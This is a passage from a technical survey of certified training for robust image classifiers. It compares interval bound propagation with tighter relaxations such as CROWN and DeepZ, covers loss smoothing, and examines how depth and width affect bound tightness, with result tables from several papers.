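The bounds of hBox jump when a ReLU becomes permanently active. For example, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), computed with two separate neurons, always outputs 0. For w between −1 and 1, hBox gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w rises to 1. At w = 1 neither ReLU can switch, so hBox treats both exactly, the two terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. The interval bound is much looser there, but it stays at −2 and does not jump.

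Jovanović and colleagues prove that interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous. For DeepZ, the slope λ approaches 1 as l rises to 0 and approaches 0 as u falls to 0, so the two bounding lines converge to the exact function.

### Bounds that bend

DeepZ has continuous bounds but still trains poorly. Jovanović and colleagues propose that the reason is sensitivity, which describes how complicated a bound becomes as a function of the weights. They define it by shifting the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient. Between the points where ReLUs switch, each output bound is then a ratio of two polynomials in δ, and the sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

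Intervals have sensitivity 1 because the first layer's bounds change linearly with δ, and the later layers only add these bounds up with fixed weights and apply ReLUs. The same is true of hBox.

DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which is already a ratio of functions of δ. Carrying their lines back through the layers combines many such ratios. With M neurons in each layer, the degree grows as follows:

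1. The first ReLU layer multiplies the slope by another linear function of δ, which gives degree 2.
2. The next weighted sum adds up M fractions with different denominators. Putting them over a common denominator raises the degree to 2M.
3. The next ReLU layer computes new slopes from these bounds, with degree up to 4M, and multiplies them by expressions of degree 2M. The result has degree 6M.
4. Every further weighted sum multiplies the degree by M, and every further ReLU layer multiplies it by 3.

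With h hidden layers of M neurons each, the degree can therefore reach 2 × 3ʰ⁻¹ × Mʰ. For two layers of 100 neurons the maximum is 60,000, and for four layers it is 5.4 billion. CROWN-IBP (R) avoids the tripling because it computes its slopes from interval bounds, but its degree can still reach 20,100 with two layers.

A function of such high degree can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. These figures are upper limits, though, and do not show how many minima occur along the path of a training run. The comparison also shifts only the first layer. If all the weights shifted together, interval bounds would also have a degree above 1, but only as high as the number of weight matrices, which is three for a network with two hidden layers.

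Jovanović and colleagues show gradient descent failing for both reasons, but they chose the clearest cases from small random networks. Measurements during real training are more informative. With hBox, jumps were common early on, when many ReLUs were changing state, and became rarer later. By the end of training, dense networks trained with CROWN or hBox had few jumps under the relaxation used to train them, but their certified accuracy was still low. Jovanović and colleagues infer that earlier jumps had already harmed training.

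### Other datasets and radii

They repeated the comparison on FashionMNIST (images of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. CROWN ran out of memory on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Intervals | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 74.0% | 57.0% | 70.5% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
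| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8% | 83.7% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| FashionMNIST, dense | 40.4% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 30.2% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 52.0% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 28.9% | 23.6% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 29.0% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 22.8% | – |

Training with intervals came first in five of the six tests. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP (R) was ahead by less than the usual variation between runs. The interval result for the dense MNIST network overstates the method's typical performance because it was the best of ten runs with different random seeds. Those runs averaged 70.7%, almost the same as the single result for CROWN-IBP (R).

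Continuity and sensitivity do not fully explain how the tighter relaxations rank. CROWN-IBP (R) did better than DeepZ in all six tests, even though both are highly sensitive and only CROWN-IBP (R) has jumps. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the degree of sensitivity also matters, since it is lower for CROWN-IBP (R).

The paradox also depends on the radius. On MNIST at radius 0.1, DeepZ beat intervals on both networks, by 92.5% to 89.5% on the dense one and 94.9% to 94.6% on the convolutional one.

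### Repairs that fail

Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations to remove the jumps and sensitivity that may hinder training, but improving one property usually made another worse.

CROWN's jump comes from switching between two lower lines, so one repair always uses the line v for a ReLU that could be active or inactive. This creates a new jump where the ReLU becomes inactive for every input in the region, because the lower line changes from v to 0. Using v for inactive ReLUs as well removes that jump but makes the bounds very loose. Both versions trained worse than the original CROWN. Other repairs made the switch gradual or used interval bounds for the hidden neurons. None of the modified relaxations outperformed interval bounds.

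A more controlled experiment deliberately loosened interval bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. Another added an amount that varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, with a chosen number of jumps per unit. The sawtooth version is always at least as tight as the fixed one, so with a perfect optimiser it could not do worse. The table shows average certified accuracy over four runs on MNIST at radius 0.3.

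| Width ω | No jumps | 1 jump per unit | 100 jumps per unit | 1,000 jumps per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

A network that gives the same answer for every image can score 11.3%, so training failed completely in the worst cases. This is the clearest evidence that jumps alone can ruin training. It also shows that small or rare jumps do little harm, and that the benefit of tighter bounds can outweigh that harm.

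### Rival explanations

Poor tuning could also produce the paradox, so Jovanović and colleagues varied the starting weights, optimiser, learning rate, weight penalty and amount of training data. On the convolutional network, interval training gave much better results than CROWN and DeepZ throughout. Results on the dense network were less stable. When the learning rate was doubled, the interval result fell to 61.1%, while CROWN-IBP (R) reached 70.3%.

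Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, give a related explanation based on how abruptly the loss gradient changes. A linear relaxation bounds each output by an expression g·x′ + b over the permitted inputs x′, where g and b depend on the network's weights. Suppose a training step moves the weights from θ₁ to θ₂. For each data point and class, the change in the loss gradient is then limited by

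2ε‖∇g‖ + R‖change in ∇g‖ + K‖θ₂ − θ₁‖,

where ∇g is the derivative of g with respect to the weights, R limits the size of the inputs and K is a constant. For intervals g is zero, so only the last term remains. The first term grows with the radius ε, which fits the finding that tighter relaxations do worse at large radii.

The theorem assumes that b and the class probabilities change smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) violate this assumption because their bounds jump as the weights change. The theorem therefore cannot explain the results for these three relaxations.

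Lee and colleagues also tested their explanation by designing a relaxation that is both tight and smooth. It uses intervals for the hidden neurons, as CROWN-IBP (R) does. For the output, it adjusts the slope of each ReLU's lower line with one gradient step before computing the loss. This step tightens the bound and also sets many of the slopes to zero, which makes the loss smoother. These are the certified accuracies, with the smaller of their two networks on CIFAR-10:

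| Test | Intervals | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | Adjusted slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.48% | 97.90% | 96.81% | 97.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.55% | 83.72% | 52.15% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |

The new relaxation beat intervals in all four tests, so tighter bounds do not always give worse networks, even at large radii. The hybrid method CROWN-IBP, which starts training with CROWN-IBP (R) and gradually switches to intervals, also often beats pure interval training. Lee and colleagues attribute its success to the smoother interval loss at the end of training.

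Another hypothesis is that tighter relaxations over-regularise the network, restricting its weights so much that it loses capacity. Lee and colleagues suggest that poor optimisation may cause this. Training usually starts at a small perturbation radius, where tight bounds give a low loss. The network then settles into weights suited to that radius and cannot adapt as the radius grows. However, later experiments suggest that tight relaxations restrict the weights too little at large radii.

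### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Instead of changing the relaxation, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, change the loss. They replace the loss L(θ) with its average over random changes to the weights,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + z),

where each entry of z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They prove that the smoothed loss has no jumps and has derivatives of every order, as long as the original loss doesn't grow too fast. Smoothing also makes local minima shallower.

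In the example ReLU(x + w) + 1, CROWN's bound drops by 1 at w = 0, but the gradients on either side don't reflect the drop. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 gives the bound a slope of about −3.5 there, which gradient descent can use.

The amount of smoothing has to be right. On one small network, σ = 0.000001 left an unwanted local minimum in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

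Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. The gradient-free method, policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), needs only loss values. For many random vectors z, it computes the difference between the losses at θ + z and θ − z. It estimates the gradient by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its difference in loss. The main experiments used 128 pairs, so each step explored only 128 directions in a space of several thousand weights.

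The gradient-based method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weights. Two samples were enough in the experiments. But RGS can miss jumps in the loss, and Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that it does not in general recover the smoothed gradient when there are jumps. In the example at w = 0, the ordinary slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so RGS gives +0.5 on average instead of −3.5.

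### Results against interval training

For PGPE, Balauca and colleagues used networks with 5,200 parameters on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so no training method had the advantage of a matching certifier.

| Test | Intervals, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
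| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, the order reversed and CROWN beat intervals in every test, partly because intervals did worse with PGPE than with ordinary training. CROWN with PGPE beat ordinary interval training only at the two small radii, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. Unlike the ordinary runs, the PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks.

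RGS made larger networks possible. The next table adds TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and MTL-IBP, a leading method that combines an interval loss with adversarial training. All the networks have four hidden layers.

| Test | Intervals | MTL-IBP | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
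| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

CROWN with RGS had the best result at all three small radii, but the paradox is weak there. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN without smoothing already beat intervals by 7.8 points, and smoothing added another 1.8. At the large radii, where the paradox is strongest, CROWN with RGS still did worse than plain intervals.

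Starting from interval-trained weights raised its results at the large radii to 88.69% and 29.25%, close to those of MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that many more ReLUs can switch at large radii, and that training then needs the stronger restriction that interval bounds impose to keep the network certifiable. They also say jumps, sharp changes and local minima may not be the only causes of the paradox.

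### Cost and later work

Both smoothing methods require a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, PGPE with CROWN took about 840 GPU-hours on the 6,800-parameter network, calculated from the reported time per pass and number of passes. RGS took about 350 GPU-hours on a 281,000-parameter network, compared with one hour for intervals and about three for MTL-IBP. RGS only doubles the training time of CROWN, so most of the extra time goes into computing CROWN's bounds.

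The largest networks trained this way had 1.25 million parameters. One of them reached 59.34% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP on the same architecture. But MTL-IBP reached 63.24% with a network of 17.2 million parameters, which Balauca and colleagues considered too large for CROWN with RGS.

Because PGPE needs no gradients, it can also use relaxations that gradient descent cannot. Balauca and colleagues tried α-CROWN, a tighter version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of the lower lines. On a network with 1,100 parameters, it certified 85.15% of MNIST images at radius 0.1, compared with 85.00% for CROWN with PGPE and 82.46% for ordinary interval training. They note that PGPE could train with multi-neuron relaxations, which can bound functions such as the maximum of two numbers exactly. No published work appears to have done this, or to have scaled loss smoothing to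 the larger networks.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) take another approach to training with tighter bounds in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. They use zonotopes, the sets DeepZ uses, and give each possible output its own gradient so that training can shrink the whole output set. On six-layer convolutional networks, their average certified accuracy was slightly higher than that of interval training on MNIST at radius 0.1 (95.89% against 95.58%) and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (37.79% against 36.83%). It was lower on SVHN at 0.01 (39.60% against 46.93%) and almost zero on TinyImageNet. They certified all networks with zonotopes, which may understate the interval results, since DeepZ often fails on interval-trained networks.

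Intervals were still the standard choice in 2026. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes this to their favourable optimisation properties, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* says that all recent leading methods rely on them. In November 2026, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* still cited the finding by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations do not necessarily improve certified training.

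## Deeper against wider: what helps image classifiers trained with interval bounds

The theorem on alternating points showed that interval proofs can need a second hidden layer, but it doesn't imply that still deeper networks are easier to certify. In 2023, Mao and colleagues found that adding layers to image classifiers trained with interval bounds stops helping at a moderate depth and then makes them worse, while widening them usually helps slightly. They explain this with a measure of how much precision interval bounds lose in a given network.

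### Propagation tightness

For any box of inputs, there is a smallest box that contains all the network's outputs. Interval arithmetic usually returns a larger one. Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the radius of the smallest box divided by the radius of the interval box. A tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact, and a tightness near 0 means they are very loose.

For a network without ReLUs, the formulas for two layers extend to any number of layers. If the weight matrices are W₁ to W_L and every input has radius ε, then

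smallest radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁|ε, interval radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|ε,

each multiplied by a vector of ones. As with two layers, only the first formula lets terms with opposite signs cancel.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two linear layers, each with weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds and subtracts these to give 2x₁ and 2x₂. For an input box of radius 1, the smallest output box therefore has radius 2. Interval bounds use the absolute values of the weights, and the product of those matrices has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so the interval box has radius 4 and the tightness is ½. A network that doubles its inputs in the first layer and copies them in the second computes the same function with a tightness of 1.

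In a ReLU network, tightness varies from input to input. Close to a given input, no ReLU switches and the network is linear, so Mao and colleagues remove the inactive neurons and apply the formulas to the rest. This estimate is exact only for very small boxes. On a small MNIST network, its average error against the true tightness, computed with an exact solver, was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at radius 0.1.

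### Tightness before training

Training starts from random weights, which give very loose bounds. Take two layers with d neurons between them. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size grows like √d. Interval arithmetic adds up d absolute values, and their sum grows like d. For normally distributed weights, the ratio of the expected radii is

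τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)).

At width 500, roughly the size of the last hidden layer in the standard network for this research, the tightness is 0.056, so the interval box is about 18 times too wide.

The loss of tightness compounds as layers are added. Mao and colleagues prove that a linear network with L weight matrices and at least d neurons in every hidden layer has tightness at most τ(d) to the power L/2, with L/2 rounded down. They count weight matrices as layers, so a seven-layer network has six hidden layers. If each hidden layer has 500 neurons, the tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the interval box is at least 5,700 times too wide.

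The true loss is much larger, because the proof groups the layers in pairs and does not count the precision lost between pairs. In a wide linear network, each hidden layer contributes a factor of about 0.056, so six hidden layers give about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

ReLUs raise the tightness of a wide two-layer network by only a factor of about √2, because about half of them are inactive at the start of training, which halves the effective width. Making all the weights smaller does not help, since it shrinks both boxes equally.

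### When interval bounds are exact

In a two-layer linear network, an input affects an output along several paths, one through each hidden neuron. The effect along a path is the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues show that interval bounds are exact if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have effects with opposite signs.

This condition severely restricts a network whose weights are all nonzero. Suppose the score for "cat" rises when either of two pixels gets brighter. Each hidden neuron must then respond to both pixels in the same direction. The score for "dog" must therefore rise with both pixels or fall with both, so the network cannot learn that dogs are bright at one pixel and dark at the other. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 of 100 when d is 10. The condition gets stricter with more layers because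 more paths must agree in sign.

Setting some weights to zero can prevent cancellation between paths. If each hidden neuron copies a different input, every input reaches each output along only one path. The second layer can then have any weights, but the hidden layer needs as many neurons as there are inputs.

Another theorem from Mao and colleagues shows that narrowing a layer can enlarge the box around an input. Suppose the data have many coordinates but lie in a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace. A linear layer with k neurons can encode every data point, and a second layer can reconstruct it perfectly. But the radius of a box around the point grows by a factor of about √(2k/π) even with the best possible bounds, and by about 2k/π with interval bounds. For k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. With one neuron per coordinate, the network can copy its input, and the box keeps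 its size.

### What training does to tightness

Interval training can make these bounds much tighter. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small step that reduces the part of the loss due to the input radius does not lower tightness. The theorem assumes that all entries of the product matrix have the same tightness, and that weight changes affect the interval radii by a much larger proportion than the exact radii. They have since formalised all their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

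They also measured tightness in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with each of five methods. Three of them fall between adversarial and interval training. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R adds them as a mild penalty, and SABR computes them for only a small box inside the permitted region.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
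|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| Intervals | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, methods with higher tightness had lower ordinary accuracy. At radius 2/255, ordinary accuracy was 81.2% with adversarial training and 63.0% with interval bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

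A complete verifier certified the networks, so a network could be certified even if its interval bounds were loose. IBP-R did best at the small radius with a tightness of only 0.033, while the two tightest networks did best at the large radius. On a seven-layer network at 2/255, shrinking the box in SABR also raised ordinary and certified accuracy until the tightness fell below 0.5. Training with interval bounds over the whole region therefore restricts a network more than necessary at small radii.

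### The depth and width sweeps

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of depth by using interval training on convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers, on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They measured how well each network fit its training data by the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Tightness after training fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose.

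They then kept seven layers and varied the width from half to 16 times the standard. Certified accuracy on the training images rose steadily with width, though the gains got smaller. Tightness fell gradually as width increased.

Mao and colleagues argue that a deep network starts with such loose bounds that training has to restrict the weights heavily to tighten them. The rise in tightness beyond seven layers fits this explanation. They add that width should do less harm, because initial tightness falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

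In a linear network with six hidden layers, making every layer 16 times as wide lowers the initial tightness by a factor of about 4⁶, or 4,096. Adding three layers of width 500 lowers it by a factor of about 5,700. The two changes loosen the initial bounds by similar amounts, yet only the extra width helped, so initial tightness is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Width also gives a network more room to keep its inputs separate, as the theorem on reconstruction suggests.

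The drop beyond seven layers must come largely from training, because a deeper network can imitate a shallower one. Values are never negative after a ReLU, so an extra layer that copies its input leaves the values and intervals unchanged. If the added layers are wide enough to do this, a 13-layer network can match the certified accuracy of any seven-layer network, but gradient descent did not find weights that do so.

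The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the theorems. On the alternating points, a second hidden layer allows interval proofs that no network with one hidden layer can provide at the same output size. A tenth layer may add nothing the task needs and make good weights harder to find. The constructions that approximate any continuous function also use no more than six hidden layers and rely on width for everything else. The standard seven-layer network has six hidden layers too, but that is a coincidence, since the networks in the proof are astronomically wide.

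The best depth also depends on the certificate. LipNeXt's orthogonal layers preserve distances, so its certificate does not loosen with every layer. At a fixed size, LipNeXt performed best with 32 layers.

### Wider networks on test images

On test images, the gains from width were small. Mao and colleagues compared the standard seven-layer network with one four times as wide on MNIST and twice as wide on the other datasets. These are some of their certified accuracies:

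| Test | Training | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Intervals | 93.26% | 93.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

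The paper says that greater width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but certified accuracy fell slightly with interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The largest gain in the table is 1.2 points. Width matters much more when a network starts out narrow. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%, while tightness fell only from 0.87 to 0.80.

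Better training settings can help more than doubling the width. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for good settings and reached 64.44% with SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 using the standard seven-layer network, compared with 63.28% for the network twice as wide. However, they chose the settings using the test images, as is common in this field, and their comparison shows that this inflates the results.

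### Initialisation and residual connections

Deep networks might also do badly because of their initial weights. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much the average interval grows from one layer to the next at the start of training. If each neuron has n inputs, the interval grows by a factor of n/2 times the average absolute weight. With a common initialisation this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. They proposed drawing the initial weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1.

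Mao and colleagues used this initialisation, so growing intervals alone do not explain their depth result. The interval loss at the start of training barely changed with depth, but tightness still fell exponentially. The smaller weights stop the intervals from growing, but they also shrink the signal the network uses to tell images apart. Without biases, a layer with n inputs typically multiplies the size of that signal by √(π/n), so a layer with 500 inputs shrinks it about 13-fold.

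Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of images, restores the signal but also enlarges the intervals. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can weaken the effect of their initialisation, though it did not cancel that effect in their experiments. They still recommend batch normalisation because it keeps more neurons active. Interval training tends to make neurons permanently inactive, since inactive neurons have tighter bounds, and too many inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity.

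Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make ordinary training of very deep networks easier, but they do not necessarily tighten interval bounds. If x lies between −1 and 1 and a layer computes −x/2, adding the input gives x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns the wider range of −1.5 to 1.5.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) measured the interval loss of three untrained networks on CIFAR-10. The loss of a seven-layer network was almost 100 times that of a five-layer one, and the loss of PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, was several orders of magnitude larger still. Reducing this loss also lowered empirical robustness more in the residual network than in the other two. But the residual network is deeper and also has different connections, so the comparison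 cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the connections.

### A later test with separate tuning

Another weakness of the depth sweep is that deeper networks may need different training settings, but Mao and colleagues describe only one learning rate and one schedule for raising the radius on CIFAR-10.

Kaulen and colleagues separately tuned and compared networks with five, seven and nine layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, along with narrow and wide versions of the seven-layer network. For each training method, they looked for the Pareto front, which is the set of networks that no other network beats on both ordinary and certified accuracy.

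The wide seven-layer network did very well with every method, but it wasn't always the best choice. With SABR, the standard-width network made up more than half of the front, mainly where certified accuracy was highest. The fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP each included one five-layer network. The paper lists no nine-layer network on any front.

Separate tuning therefore did not remove the drop, so the single recipe is a less likely explanation for it. The test is limited, though, because it stops at nine layers and every network used Shi and colleagues' initialisation. Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They gave the verifier 300 seconds per image, instead of the 1,000 in their main experiments, and warn that the shorter limit may favour smaller networks.

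### Width and depth under adversarial training

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) seem to find that width has the opposite effect in adversarial training. They call an image stable if an attack cannot change the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and robust if it is both stable and correctly classified.

They trained 34-layer residual networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty for unstable predictions, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss. The table shows results under a PGD attack at radius 8/255, first with the usual λ of 6 and then with the best λ for each width.

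| Relative width | λ | Ordinary accuracy | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With λ fixed at 6, wider networks were less stable, and the widest was slightly less robust than the middle one. The best λ was larger for wider networks, and with the best λ for each width, all three were stable on about 72% of the images. The widest was then the most robust because it classified more images correctly.

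Interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows a weaker form of the same pattern. Doubling the width raised ordinary accuracy from 47.35% to 47.83% and lowered certified accuracy by 0.19 points. With SABR, doubling the width raised both. The two papers also use different measures, since one reports stability under attack and the other reports certified accuracy.

Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theorem about very wide networks whose weights move little during training. The theorem gives an upper bound on how steeply the loss can change near an input, and this bound grows with the square root of width times depth. An upper bound does not prove that the loss is steeper in wider networks, but measurements during training agreed with the bound.

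Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, also studied networks whose weights change little during training, but they considered random perturbations instead of attacks and reached a different conclusion. Their bound on the average change in the output first rises with width and then falls towards a constant. As layers are added, the bound shrinks exponentially with LeCun initialisation but can grow polynomially with He initialisation.

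He and LeCun initialisation differ only in scale, with He weights √2 times as large. Without biases, rescaling every weight by this factor does not change the class a ReLU network predicts. At the start of training, a perturbation therefore changes the scores of a deep network with LeCun initialisation less only because those scores are smaller, and it changes the predicted class just as easily.

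## How far certified image classifiers have come

Most of the highest certified accuracies in the maximum norm currently come from networks with seven layers. Interval training also performed best at this depth in experiments by Mao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the best seven-layer networks may now be as robust as adversarially trained networks of the same design. At radius 8/255, the certified accuracy of interval-based methods has risen by less than one percentage point since 2021.

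### The gap in 2023

Certified training used to produce networks that were both less robust and less accurate than those from adversarial training. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues compared adversarial training with four kinds of certified training, all of which minimised a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so networks that were robust but hard to certify were not penalised.

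On CIFAR-10, the best certified networks were still up to 25 percentage points less accurate than the adversarially trained ones on ordinary images, and up to 15 points less accurate under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. On MNIST in the maximum norm, however, the best certified network withstood attacks better.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues traced the gap to unstable ReLUs, which can be active or inactive within the permitted region. Relaxations are much looser for these ReLUs than for others. In experiments, the gap widened with the perturbation radius on both CIFAR-10 and synthetic data whose two classes lay on concentric spheres. On the synthetic data, it also widened as the spheres moved closer together.

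### Training on an estimate instead of a bound

The methods that narrowed this gap no longer minimise an upper bound. They minimise an estimate that combines interval bounds with an attack.

MTL-IBP does this most directly. Its loss is

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss,

for some α between 0 and 1. A close relative, CC-IBP, mixes the differences between class scores in the same way and computes the loss afterwards.

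SABR instead applies interval bounds to a small part of the permitted region:

1. An attack finds a harmful input within the permitted box.
2. SABR takes a smaller box, whose radius is a fraction λ of the original, and centres it as close to the harmful input as it can without leaving the permitted box.
3. Interval arithmetic passes the small box through the network, and training minimises the resulting loss.

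Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, the radius is 0.10, and the attack raises the pixel to 0.60. With λ = 0.2, the small box has radius 0.02 and its centre moves to 0.58, so it covers values from 0.56 to 0.60. The interval bounds are sound for those values but do not cover values from 0.40 to 0.56.

TAPS divides the network instead of the input region. It passes interval bounds through the first part, then runs an adversarial attack on the second part, searching within the box those bounds define. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS also connects the gradients of the two parts so that training can adjust both.

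With all three methods, a low training loss on an image no longer certifies that image. For example, if the adversarial loss is 0.2, the interval loss is 30 and α is 0.004, the MTL-IBP loss is about 0.32. A sound upper bound of 0.32 would certify the image because it is below ln 2, but the sound upper bound here is the interval loss of 30.

The guarantee comes from a complete verifier, which checks the network after training. Any proof it produces is valid regardless of how the network was trained, and it does not require tight interval bounds.

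In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, SABR and MTL-IBP stay much closer to plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 2/255, SABR's small box has 1% of the full radius, and MTL-IBP gives the interval loss a weight of 0.4%. At 8/255, these figures are 70% and 50%.

The results follow the same pattern. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports the figures below from a benchmark that tuned all the methods in one framework. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. The TAPS column shows the better of TAPS and its variant STAPS.

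| Test | Intervals | SABR | TAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 77.1% / 64.2% | 78.8% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 30.6% / 21.0% | 30.6% / 22.3% | 36.0% / 27.7% |

Replacing the sound bound with MTL-IBP's estimate adds more than eight points of certified accuracy at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255, although ordinary accuracy at 8/255 rises by about six points.

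### Certified and adversarially trained networks in 2026

In their report on the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. It left some images undecided, so a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and that figure plus the undecided share.

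The next table compares these ranges with results for adversarially trained networks from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which have the same seven-layer convolutional design (CNN-7). For the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

| Test | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust, at least | Robust, at most |
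|---|---|---|---|---|
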